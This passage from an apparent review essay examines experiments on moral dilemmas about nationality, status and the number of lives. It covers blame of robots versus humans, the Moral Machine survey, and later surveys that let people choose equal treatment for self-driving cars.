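Two further experiments by Uhlmann and colleagues concern whether the nationality of civilians affects how many deaths an army may cause, the question on which Kasher and Yadlin disagreed with Margalit and Walzer. Early in the Iraq War, 144 Californian students read about military leaders who ordered an attack, foreseeing but not intending that it would kill innocent civilians. Either American forces attacked Iraqi insurgents and Iraqi civilians died, or insurgents attacked American forces and American civilians died. Conservatives were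 more willing to accept the American attack than the insurgent one, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

The two versions differ in who attacks and who benefits, as well as who dies. A conservative student might have cared equally about all the civilians but thought only the American side had a just cause. The experiment therefore can't show that these students valued Iraqi lives less.

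In the other experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism, then read one of the same two stories. When the victims were Iraqi, support for the attack averaged 4.17 on a seven-point scale among students who had seen the patriotic words and 3.59 among those who had seen the multicultural words. When the victims were American, the words made no reliable difference. The overall pattern was barely statistically significant, and fewer than 50 students read each story, so this result is less certain than the others.

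The survey experiment in *Weighing Lives in War* avoids the main problem because the attacker is always American. Participants considered a fictional United States operation in Afghanistan and were significantly more willing to accept the accidental deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones. This is better evidence of national partiality, and it concerns harming people, a context in which even many defenders of partiality think nationality should not count.

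University of Connecticut's *Prejudice & the Moral Scope of Concern* describes a different series of experiments, by the psychologist Felicia Pratto and colleagues, on how much the number of foreign deaths matters to people. They studied American and British participants around the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. When a choice affected only one country, even an enemy, most participants tried to avoid deaths. When they had to choose between their own country's soldiers and Iraqi civilians, most chose certain losses for the Iraqis over uncertain losses for their own side. They treated an ally's lives much like their own country's.

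Pratto and colleagues also asked people to weigh lives on one side against a material cost to the other, such as higher unemployment or fuel prices. People were more willing to accept the cost when more lives from their own country were at stake. The number of enemy lives made little difference, even when the enemies were civilians and the cost would fall on the participants' own country.

That finding causes trouble for the idea of an exchange rate. Suppose someone would accept a cost *C* to save enemy civilians, however many there are. Each life is then worth

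*C*/*n*

to that person, where *n* is the number of civilians. With ten civilians each life is worth a tenth of *C*, and with 1,000 it is worth a thousandth, so the value of one life has fallen a hundredfold. An exchange rate measured with ten foreigners would badly mispredict the same person's choice when 1,000 are in danger. It also means that "many foreigners" in the citizen dilemma is too vague for an experiment. A researcher needs to try several numbers and check whether the answers change at all.

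### Robots and people in the same dilemma

In all these experiments, a person or an army makes the choice. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked whether people apply the same standards to a robot. In their two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, either a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save several.

Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more when it did not make it. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the human, but still blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing. People may consider an act permissible but still blame the person who does it, because they think worse of someone willing to do it.

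*Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reported three more studies that found the contrast within each kind of agent. With one life set against four, people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, and blamed a human more for acting. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared Japan with the United States. The two countries differed somewhat in how far people treated robots as moral agents, but in both, people put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. The finding has held up several times and in two cultures, but Malle and Scheutz took part in every one of these studies, so an independent replication would be more reassuring.

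Scheutz and Malle hope such results can help set requirements for robots whose actions have to be as acceptable as possible to humans. Their claim is about acceptance, so LaCroix's objection doesn't apply to it.

The results bear on Woollard's open question of whether a driverless car is more like a bystander or a driver. People seem less ready to excuse a robot than a human for doing nothing, so they may see the robot as more like a driver. But most of them imagined a mechanical-looking robot, and they may think differently about a car's software or a language model with no body.

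The extra blame for inaction could also mislead an experimenter studying rank. In the swapped ruler dilemma, people who blame a robot for staying on course may object to it sparing the ruler, or they may simply dislike robots that do nothing.

### Nationality when a machine chooses

No published experiment appears to have varied the victims' nationality while asking people to judge a machine's choice. Researchers have varied nationality in dilemmas where a human chooses, and they have compared robots with humans in dilemmas about the number of victims. Tests of language models do vary nationality, but they measure what the model chooses, not what people want it to choose.

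The missing result is hard to guess. People who expect a robot to save the greater number may also expect it to ignore nationality. But a machine has an owner, and people may feel that a drone paid for by their taxes should put them first.

An experiment could settle the matter with four groups of respondents. Each group would read that a trolley is about to kill five foreigners and can be diverted toward one person. The chooser is either a human or a robot, and the lone person is either a foreigner or a compatriot. For each kind of chooser, the national preference is

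*g* = share who would divert toward a foreigner − share who would divert toward a compatriot

Suppose the shares are 85% and 70% for a human chooser, and 85% and 80% for a robot. Then *g* is 15 points for the human and 5 for the robot, which means people hold the robot to a more impartial standard. If *g* is the same for both, people hold them to an equally impartial standard.

Such an experiment would need about 500 respondents in each group, or 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point gap by the usual statistical standard. Malle and colleagues had 316 across their first two experiments. A fuller version would also vary the robot's owner, for example by comparing a private owner with a coastguard.

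### Imagined victims and single acts

The best of these experiments are good tests of whether a particular fact about a victim changes people's answers. Researchers assign people to versions at random, so the groups should be alike on average. Each person sees only one version, so nobody can adjust one answer to match another. If only the name differs, as in the lifeboat case, something about the name must have caused the difference in answers.

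It is less certain that the same fact would matter in a real emergency. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argue that psychologists have relied too heavily on sensational sacrificial dilemmas and paid too little attention to whether the results apply elsewhere. Researchers who always use the same kind of story may also find connections between people's answers that come from the story itself.

In some recent experiments, participants have real power over other people. In Dickinson (2026), *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, the "victims" on each track are other participants who stand to lose money. Participants' answers to imaginary trolley questions four to five years earlier predicted their choices in this task. That is encouraging, though losing a payment is far less serious than losing a life. *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, a researcher's account in Psyche,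 describes a harsher design, in which participants could look someone in the eye and press a button to have that person receive pain instead of several others. Either design would suit a test of nationality, since the experimenter would only need to tell participants where the people on each side came from.

Student samples are less of a worry for the preference for Switch over Footbridge than for national preference. The preference for Switch appears in every country studied at scale, so it probably doesn't depend on who took part. But Swann et al. chose Spaniards because about 40% of them are fused with their country, compared with about 20% of Americans, and the Californian students who judged attacks in Iraq did so while their own country was fighting there. Results from either group are therefore weak evidence about Kenyans or Peruvians in peacetime.

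For machines, the biggest limitation is that nearly all these experiments test judgments of a single act rather than a manufacturer's rule. People who forgive one frightened bystander for sparing a compatriot might still object to a million cars designed to do the same. The students who read about both Tyrone and Chip treated them almost identically, which gives some reason to expect a difference, since anyone drafting a rule also has to think about both victims at once. People who read a news report about one crash see only one victim, and may judge the machine by a standard they would reject if they were writing its rules.

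## The Moral Machine survey of 40 million decisions

Most experiments described so far varied one or two features of the victims and had at most a few hundred participants. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, varied nine features at once and collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. They also asked what a self-driving car should do, whereas most earlier researchers had asked about a human bystander.

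### Thirteen crashes at a time

The Moral Machine, a website that works like a game, opened in June 2016 and spread by word of mouth and through popular YouTubers. By the end of 2017, about 2.3 million people had used it, in ten languages. Users see a drawing of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car is certain to kill one group of one to five characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Some groups are crossing the road, while others are inside the car and will die if it hits a barrier. Users click on the outcome they prefer, with no time limit.

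Each session has 13 crashes. Twelve test the victims' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two crashes for each feature, and the last is completely random. The software also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. An executive is therefore as likely as a homeless person to be in the car's path, so a general reluctance to swerve can't be mistaken for a preference for executives.

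The characters include executives, doctors, ordinary adults, criminals and homeless people. To measure status more cleanly, Awad and colleagues based their main analysis on executives and homeless people. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that users could tell them apart because some figures carried briefcases and others were hunched and wore tattered coats. The two groups in these crashes were always the same size. The researchers add in a footnote that they don't endorse valuing any human above another.

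No character holds public office. An executive is the closest to a ruler, but an executive's death is unlikely to start a civil war. The characters also have no nationality. The researchers used internet addresses to work out which country each user was in, so the national results compare opinions between countries and don't measure whether people would favour a compatriot.

### What the average effect measures

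Awad and colleagues separated the nine factors by calculating an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each. This is the average change in the chance of being spared when one feature of the victims changes and the others vary at random. The table shows the calculation for status, using invented figures and four equally common situations.

| Situation | Users spare the executive | Users spare the homeless person | Difference |
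|---|---|---|---|
| Both on foot, executive in the car's path | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both on foot, homeless person in the car's path | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Executive in the car, homeless person on foot | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Homeless person in the car, executive on foot | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

The AMCE for status in this example is 0.30. Since the homeless person survives whenever the executive dies, the two percentages in each row add up to 100. If *p* is the average share of choices that spare the executive, then

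AMCE = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

An AMCE of 0 means that users have no preference on average, and an AMCE of 1 means that they always spare the executive.

Very different states of public opinion could produce an AMCE of 0.30. This would happen if 30% of users always spared the executive and the other 70% ignored status, if 65% always spared the executive and 35% always spared the homeless person, or if every user spared the executive 65% of the time. The figure equals the share of people who prefer executives only in the first case.

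### Number, status and age

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The last column uses the formula above to convert each into an approximate share of choices.

| Preference | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 67.5% |
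| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Users spared the executives in about two of every three status crashes. This effect is about 70% as large as the effect of age, which is surprising because the American students who answered questionnaires in the 1990s gave little weight to membership of an elite. The comparison with homeless people may explain much of the gap. Executives differ more from them than from ordinary citizens, and Cikara and colleagues found that people are especially willing to sacrifice the homeless. Some of the 0.35 effect may therefore reflect low regard for homeless people, which would not lead users to spare a ruler over ordinary commuters.

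The preference for staying on course is tiny. Users seem to see the car as more like Foot's driver than a bystander. This agrees with Malle and colleagues' finding that people are less ready to excuse a robot for doing nothing. The small preference also suggests that swapping who is in the vehicle's path would have little effect on these users' choices in a ruler dilemma.

For number, Awad and colleagues put the same characters on both sides and then added one to four more to one side. The effect rises with each additional character. With two extra characters it is about equal to the overall average of 0.51, so it is lower with one and higher with three or four. Each of the four sets contains about 1.5 million observations, so the average gives them almost equal weight. Writing *e*₁ to *e*₄ for the four effects, an average equal to *e*₂ implies

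*e*₂ − *e*₁ = (*e*₃ − *e*₂) + (*e*₄ − *e*₂)

Going from one extra character to two therefore makes more difference than going from two to three.

Someone who simply counts lives would save the larger group every time, whether it had one more member or four. Since the effect grows, some users must be deciding some other way. Some may think that one extra life doesn't justify killing people who are crossing legally, but that four extra lives do. Others may share Lawlor's view that a small difference in numbers need not decide the matter. The extra characters could also be dogs or cats, so the larger group sometimes had no more people than the smaller one.

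### Why the status effect is not a price

The status effect doesn't measure how many homeless people, or ordinary people, one executive outweighs. One user might look at status only to break ties, while another might think an executive is worth 20 homeless people. Both would spare one executive over one homeless person, and both would save an executive and two other people over an executive alone, so their answers to the status and number crashes would be identical. But if the choice were between five homeless people and one executive, the first user would save the five and the second would save the executive.

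The size of an effect depends partly on which crashes the researchers decided to show, so we can't divide one effect by the other and conclude that an executive's status is worth 0.35/0.51, or about 0.7, of an extra life. Suppose half the status crashes had put executives against executives or homeless people against homeless people. Someone facing a person of the same status survives half the time on average, so the executives' overall survival rate would fall from 67.5% to 58.75%, and the homeless people's would rise from 32.5% to 41.25%. The AMCE would drop from 0.35 to 0.175 even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

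The researchers later added a small proportion of crashes between similar groups but left them out of the main results. They expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of status, age, gender, fitness and species and leave the effect of number unchanged. The ratio of 0.7 would then have been about 0.35.

The random crash in each session is more promising, because it can put one executive against five homeless people. These crashes are one in 13 of the total, or about 3 million decisions. Awad and colleagues used some of them to compare characters who appeared alone, and found, for example, that users were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult. The data are public, so someone could search them for the number of people at which users stop saving an executive. But no group has more than five members, so if users still saved the executive over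 five others, the search would show only that the number is higher than five.

None of this settles the ruler dilemma, because finding a ruler's switching point would take crashes with a head of state in them.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. Unexpectedly, Czechs answered like Latin Americans, and Sri Lankans like western Europeans.

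The preference for higher status is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The effect of status ranges from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 across countries, so users spared the executives in about 60% of status crashes at the low end and 75% at the high end. The effect of number varies less, from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that countries differ in how strong the preferences are but not in their direction.

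Users in countries with more economic inequality favoured higher-status characters more strongly. Across 98 countries, the rank correlation between inequality and this preference was 0.41, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The preference was weaker in countries with a stronger rule of law (a correlation of −0.3).

The researchers suggest several explanations for the link with inequality. People who see inequality every day may come to accept it in their moral judgments, or egalitarian norms may reduce both inequality and the preference for executives. In the supplement to their paper, they add that well-off people may be overrepresented among the users, especially in unequal countries, and might be favouring people like themselves. But across the whole survey, a user's own income had little effect on any of the nine preferences, which is some evidence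 against this last explanation.

Whatever the cause, the link is a reason not to program cars to follow local opinion on status. Doing so would give poor people the least protection in the countries where they are already furthest behind.

The preference for saving more lives is stronger in individualistic countries, which emphasise personal freedom and achievement, than in collectivistic ones, which emphasise belonging to a group. The correlation is 0.5 across 87 countries. Awad and colleagues think that people who stress the distinctive value of each individual will see more value in a larger number of individuals. That is plausible, but a national correlation can't show how any particular person reasons. The survey also can't test whether people in collectivistic countries are more partial to their compatriots, as one might guess, because the characters have no nationality.

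### Who played the game

The users chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. About half a million filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Men outnumbered women by roughly three to one, and the most common age was 18.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and tell policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They argue that testing nine factors on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be nearly impossible, and that their users resemble the people most likely to buy driverless cars early. They reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and the effects changed little, apart from the weak preference for pedestrians. They also point out that the national results fit known cultural and economic patterns, which would be unlikely if users had clicked at random.

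These are good replies to the charge that the data are noise, but they don't show that the averages are right. If people everywhere who enjoy the game care 0.1 more about status than their neighbours do, every national figure is 0.1 too high, but the correlation with inequality stays the same. Reweighting doesn't remove this error, because it assumes that an 18-year-old man who visits the site thinks like one who doesn't. The people most likely to buy a driverless car are also a poor sample of those it might hit, who include homeless people.

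Other critics object that the crashes are unrealistic. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, calls them barely plausible, since a car would have to lose its brakes at motorway speed in a pedestrian zone. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks it is a fatal flaw that users always know exactly who will die. The philosopher Patrick Lin replies that most scientific experiments are artificial too. Paulo and colleagues mention a related defence, that an unrealistic case can still be informative if researchers compare it with a similar one. This defence works well for the claim that status influences people's answers, but less well for the exact figure of 0.35 or the idea that car makers should act on it.

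### Public preferences as guidance for machines

The researchers' main reason for consulting the public is that people won't buy driverless cars or tolerate them on the road if they reject the cars' rules, and the advice of ethicists will then be "useless". The researchers recommend that policymakers at least know what the public prefers, without necessarily following it. They name three preferences as building blocks for machine ethics: sparing humans, sparing more lives and sparing the young. They don't include status in this list, and they recognise that the preference for the young conflicts with Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving.

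People's views on what a car should do don't reliably predict what they will buy. In earlier studies, three of the Moral Machine researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 people, who thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally but would rather own one that put its passengers first.

John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), accuses the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality, the law and what driverless cars can do. He reconstructs their reasoning in four steps and rejects all of them:

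1. Find out what outcomes the public prefers.
2. Claim that the public accepts these preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that their cars have the best solutions.
3. Presume that public agreement gives moral licence to act on the preferences.
4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those people's deaths would save the car and its occupants.

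The third step is the most doubtful. Even if two-thirds of users would send a car toward a homeless person, that doesn't give anyone permission to do it, least of all on behalf of the homeless person, who may never have seen the website. But Harris overstates the researchers' argument. They write that public preferences need not be the main authority on policy, and their users slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, which fits badly with the fourth step. His criticism applies better to the voting system that three of the researchers proposed for automating ethical decisions.

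Ava Thomas Wright raises a different objection in *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*. Wright thinks the survey results are "largely irrelevant" to what a car should do, and would say the same of a consensus among ethicists. Wright relies on Kant's distinction between duties of right, which the state may enforce, and duties of ethics, which it may not. For Kant, an action is right if it is compatible with everyone else's equal freedom under a universal law. Duties of right concern only outward behaviour, so a machine can fulfil them without motives or free will. A machine that followed popular ethical opinion would impose some people's ethics on others.

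Wright uses this distinction to explain why it is wrong to push someone off a footbridge to save five people. The duty not to kill that person is a duty of right, while the duty to help the five is only ethical. Foot's driver faces a harder case, because the duties not to kill the one and not to kill the five are both duties of right. Enforcing duties that nobody could fulfil together would be unjust, so the law has to revise them. Wright thinks that either solution can be just if a public authority chooses it by due process, and that different places may choose differently.

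In Wright's example, five people are illegally crossing a motorway, and a driverless car can avoid them only by swerving into a motorcyclist. If the law makes manufacturers pay for every death regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs less than five. If people who were at fault can't recover damages, the car will stay on course. Wright considers both laws legitimate.

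The example assumes that every death costs the manufacturer the same amount. Where courts base compensation on lost earnings, an executive's death may cost far more than a homeless person's, so a manufacturer trying to minimise its liability would have a reason to build in the preference that Wright calls irrelevant. Wright could answer that a law with this effect would violate people's equal freedom. The law would then have to forbid manufacturers to rank victims by status, as well as settle who pays. With that addition, which seems sensible, Wright's view is a strong argument against favouring executives. Wright allows either answer on the number of lives, so legislators still need some way to choose, and they could reasonably consider public opinion.

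LaCroix is more concerned with engineers than with legislators, and calls it a category mistake to use moral dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark for image recognition works because each picture has a correct label, whereas the Moral Machine has only its users' answers. LaCroix thinks philosophers use dilemmas differently, changing one detail, noticing that their judgment changes, and looking for a principle that would explain why. He worries that companies will advertise a car as ethical because it scores well, and that researchers will gradually forget what the score measures.

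The status crashes show how badly such a score could mislead. A car that always spared the executive would match about 67.5% of the users' choices, while a car that gave both lives equal weight and chose at random would match only 50% and so rank lower. The users also had no way to choose equal treatment. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray attribute much of the apparent preference for inequality to this omission. Scoring a language model against the users' answers to the same crashes will penalise it for treating an executive and a homeless person alike.

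## Surveys that let people choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine's users couldn't choose equal treatment, so Bigman and Gray ran surveys in 2019 that offered it. Most people chose it when the victims differed in status, but far fewer did when one side had more people. Treating the victims equally doesn't determine which way a car should steer, so later researchers asked people to choose between more definite rules.

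### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray's first survey had 2,352 participants, about half in the United States and half in Britain, from samples that roughly matched each country's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups. Participants answered eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature such as the victims' age or number. Each participant saw one of two versions of the questions, chosen at random. The 1,129 people who saw the first version had to choose between two groups, for example whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

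The table gives the results for gender, age and number. Paulo and colleagues report the last two from the survey's supplement.

| Question | Forced choice | Same side when a third answer was available | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 2.1% at most | 97.9% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 60.0% | 39.7% |

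On the status question, respondents favoured the higher-status group when they had to choose between the two, as in the Moral Machine. Equal treatment was the most common choice when it was offered as a third answer, both on this question and on every other except the one about number.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups should have held similar views. At most 2.1% of the second group wanted cars to favour either gender. So at least 85.6% of people (87.7 minus 2.1) would save women if they had to choose but would rather the car ignored gender. Nearly everyone, then, used gender only because they had no other basis for choosing.

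The preferences in Bigman and Gray's forced choices run in the same direction as those in the Moral Machine but differ a lot in size, although Bigman and Gray say the results match closely. Moral Machine users spared women in about 56% of choices, compared with 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's forced choices. One likely reason is that Moral Machine users who wanted to ignore gender could use something else in the drawing to decide, such as whether the car would stay on its course. A question that mentions only men and women gives them no other basis for an answer.

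The result for number is the strangest because, taken literally, it means that almost 40% of people agree with Taurek that there is no reason to save five rather than one. But Parfit also wanted to treat the six lives equally, and he concluded that the five should be saved. A participant who agreed with Parfit could have picked the equal-treatment option and expected the car to save the larger group. Paulo and colleagues doubt that people who chose this option wanted a coin toss, since the larger group would then die about half the time and only 0.3% of participants wanted to save fewer people. That argument is weak, because someone can accept a fair coin toss without wanting the smaller group to be saved.

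### Ignoring status and still counting lives

Bigman and Gray worried that people had liked the third answer only because it didn't mention killing. In a second survey, of 843 Americans, they reworded it to describe a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Support was lower for age, at 61.1%, and 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. When the groups differed in number, 81.6% now wanted to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality.

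If 84.7% of people want cars to ignore status and 81.6% want them to save more lives, then at least 66.3% must want both, because the two groups who disagree make up no more than 33.7%. In the ruler dilemma, those people should want a car to save several citizens rather than one person of high rank. But Bigman and Gray didn't ask about rank and number together, and people answering a question about status in general may not think of a president whose death could start a war.

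In the third survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on structural features, such as how many people would die and whether it had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. This is a forced choice too, and it bundles several features together. Someone who wanted cars to favor children but not executives had to accept both preferences or neither. In the second survey 38.8% wanted to save the young, yet only 10.1% chose the car that took age into account. Evidently, many people who would count age wouldn't accept counting status and gender as well.

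Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. The same reasoning applies to nationality, though none of their questions covered it. They add that a manufacturer could achieve equal treatment cheaply by building cars that don't detect gender, age or social class.

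### The Moral Machine researchers reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can change the results, but argued that Bigman and Gray's method has the same problem. They said the first survey's third answer sounded attractive because it was the only one without the word "kill", and that it could just as accurately have said the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second survey's wording falls between these two, and for half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first survey.

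Wording may not explain all of that fall, because the participants also changed. The first survey used samples that resembled two national populations, while the second used American volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Even with the less flattering wording, 84.7% of participants in the second survey were against counting status, so the fall on that question can't have exceeded 15.3 points.

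Awad and colleagues also pointed out that the Moral Machine's users could have ignored any feature they thought irrelevant. Each crash varied at least two things, so a user who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided every crash on other grounds. If millions had done so, the average effect of age would have been close to zero. This is a good reply to the objection that the website forced people to discriminate, but ignoring a feature would have taken a lot of effort. A user would have had to notice that the two characters were unequal, decide that the difference didn't matter, and choose who died by whether the car had to swerve.

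Their best evidence comes from a part of the website whose data they had not published before. After the 13 crashes, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a user who wanted equal treatment could set it to the middle. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on their answers to the crashes. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers 585,531 sets of answers.

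For four features, users most often set the slider away from the middle, still preferring to save humans over pets, more people over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. For fitness, gender, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, they most often chose the middle, which fits the weak effects in the crash scenarios. The two measures clearly disagreed only on status. Users had favoured high-status characters in the crash scenarios but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

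Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict choices they had just made. This would have kept the sliders near their starting positions and hidden some support for equal treatment, perhaps of people of different ages. It would also make the status result more convincing, because users moved that slider toward the middle despite their reluctance. But the starting positions may have been poor estimates. Only two of the 13 crashes tested status directly, so some users may have been correcting the website's guess rather than their own bias.

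Age is the main feature still in dispute. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore it, and most slider users did not. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods imperfectly measure one stable set of preferences, or whether people's preferences are inconsistent and not yet settled. Fleischfresser concludes in *How morally egalitarian are we?* that people are more egalitarian than the Moral Machine suggested but less so than Bigman and Gray believe. That seems fair for the nine features as a whole, but the methods give largely the same results for the two that matter in the ruler dilemma, status and number of lives. When people can choose equal treatment, they want a car to disregard status, and most of them want it to save more lives.

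Awad and colleagues think the status preference in the crashes may show an implicit bias against lower-status victims, one that users would be unhappy to see a car act on. Similarly, in the experiments with Tyrone and Chip, a victim's name affected people's answers even though they said race shouldn't count. If Awad and colleagues are right, the crashes are the better guide to what sways people, but the sliders are more useful to a manufacturer writing software because they better reflect what people would endorse as a rule.

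### Outrage, coins and real money

In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that participants were morally outraged by cars programmed to deliberately kill members of one social group, such as the elderly or the young, even when the victims didn't belong to the group the participants favoured. Cars that killed members of the same groups at random provoked less outrage. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman discuss this study in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

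This suggests that a manufacturer's customers might be angry at a car that acts on a preference most of them share. But people who are less outraged by a coin toss don't necessarily want one. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) gave people the choice directly in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, and in one experiment the victims lost real money.

In the experiment, students at a large German university first did a tedious task and earned an average of €8.70, about an hour's pay for a student assistant. The computer then put them in groups of four and made one member of each group the decider. The decider could cancel one person's earnings, cancel two other people's earnings, or let the computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. Other students made the same choice hypothetically, knowing that everyone would keep their pay.

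| Choice | Hypothetical (52 deciders) | Real money (50 deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| One person loses | 55.8% | 48% |
| Two people lose | 9.6% | 6% |
| Computer chooses at random | 34.6% | 46% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that randomising was especially appealing when the losses were real. This is uncertain because there were few deciders, and a difference of a handful of people could easily be due to chance. The experiment does show that randomising still appealed to people when someone would actually suffer, even though a coin flip makes 1.5 people lose money on average and choosing directly could have limited the loss to one.

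The instructions said that the deciders would learn who had lost, so they weren't randomising to avoid finding out. To test whether they wanted to avoid responsibility, the researchers asked another 72 students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half the students gave the most points to the decider who had randomised, and 45.8% gave the most to the one who had sacrificed a single person. Many deciders therefore probably thought randomising was right, although people can also admire a convenient choice. An earlier survey of 330 people, *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, found a similar split. Slightly more respondents said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but they saw random decisions as the most just.

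Bodenschatz and colleagues then asked Americans about two decisions made by machines. In the first, an empty self-driving car must kill either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. Of 389 people, 67.6% would have it kill the one and 30.6% would have it choose at random. In the second, an algorithm can send the only available specialist to either a 50-year-old Covid-19 patient with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of 372 people, 51.1% wanted a random choice, 32.0% would save the older patient and 16.9% the younger. Randomising was more popular when it was unclear which choice would do the most good.

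Both the experiment and the car story set one person against two, the smallest possible difference in numbers. The researchers expect saving the larger group to become more attractive as the gap grows. It would therefore be a mistake to predict that 30% of people would toss a coin between a ruler and five citizens, let alone between one citizen and 1,000 foreigners.

Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers whether randomising could attract buyers who reject a car that would always sacrifice them to save a larger number of people. A car that chose at random would give its owner some chance of survival in every crash.

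### Impartiality as a negative requirement

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman think that all these surveys confuse the wish that certain facts about the victims should not influence the choice, which is impartiality in Bernard Gert's sense, with a rule that tells the car what to do. Gert's impartiality only excludes facts from the choice, so someone who has ruled out every personal feature still has no instruction to give the car.

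They illustrate the difference with a car that is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Several rules ignore gender completely:

- Under inaction, the car stays on course and the woman dies.
- Under random choice, each of them has a 50% chance of dying.
- Under alternation, the car stays on course in one crash and swerves in the next.
- A car could also always swerve to the right.

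The rule of saving more lives is impartial too, but it gives no answer here because each option kills one person.

"Equality" is a misleading name for what people want when they choose inaction. The woman dies because she is in the way, and she never has the man's chance of living. In that sense the car doesn't treat them equally, but it is still impartial because it would have done the same if the man had been in front of it.

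Some cases need two rules. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves, and it can swerve to save either one but not both. A rule to save the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way. A random choice among all three options kills both people a third of the time. A sensible program would first rule out staying on course and then choose at random between the two swerves.

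Paulo and colleagues mention a broader idea of impartiality, which requires ignoring only morally irrelevant differences. A preference for doctors over criminals might then count as impartial, because doctors do more good for society. They set this broader idea aside because people would first have to agree on which differences are relevant. The choice of definition matters for rulers, because someone who would save a president to prevent a war could claim to be impartial in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

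They also claim that people like random choice only because it is impartial. That fits De Freitas and Cikara's result, where the alternative to randomness was deliberate discrimination, but not the German experiment or the story about pedestrians, where the victims had no distinguishing personal features. Saving two unknown people over one was already impartial, yet between 30% and 46% of people still preferred to leave it to chance. Those people seem to care about giving everyone an equal chance, which is a separate demand from impartiality and closer to what Taurek defended.

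### A doctor or a homeless person

Paulo and colleagues surveyed 102 people in November 2023 to find out which rule people prefer. Participants considered a car with faulty brakes in three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a man or a woman, and a doctor or a homeless person. The first two answers to each question named a victim, and the third offered one impartial rule, either random choice, alternation or inaction. Each participant answered all nine combinations of dilemma and rule.

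Overall, people chose the impartial answer 68.1% of the time. Averaged over the three rules, they chose it most often for gender (89.5%), then for the doctor and the homeless person (73.5%), and least for age (41.2%). Averaged over the three dilemmas, they chose it 76.1% of the time when the rule was inaction, 67.0% when it was random choice and 61.1% when it was alternation. The gaps between inaction and the other two were larger than chance would normally produce.

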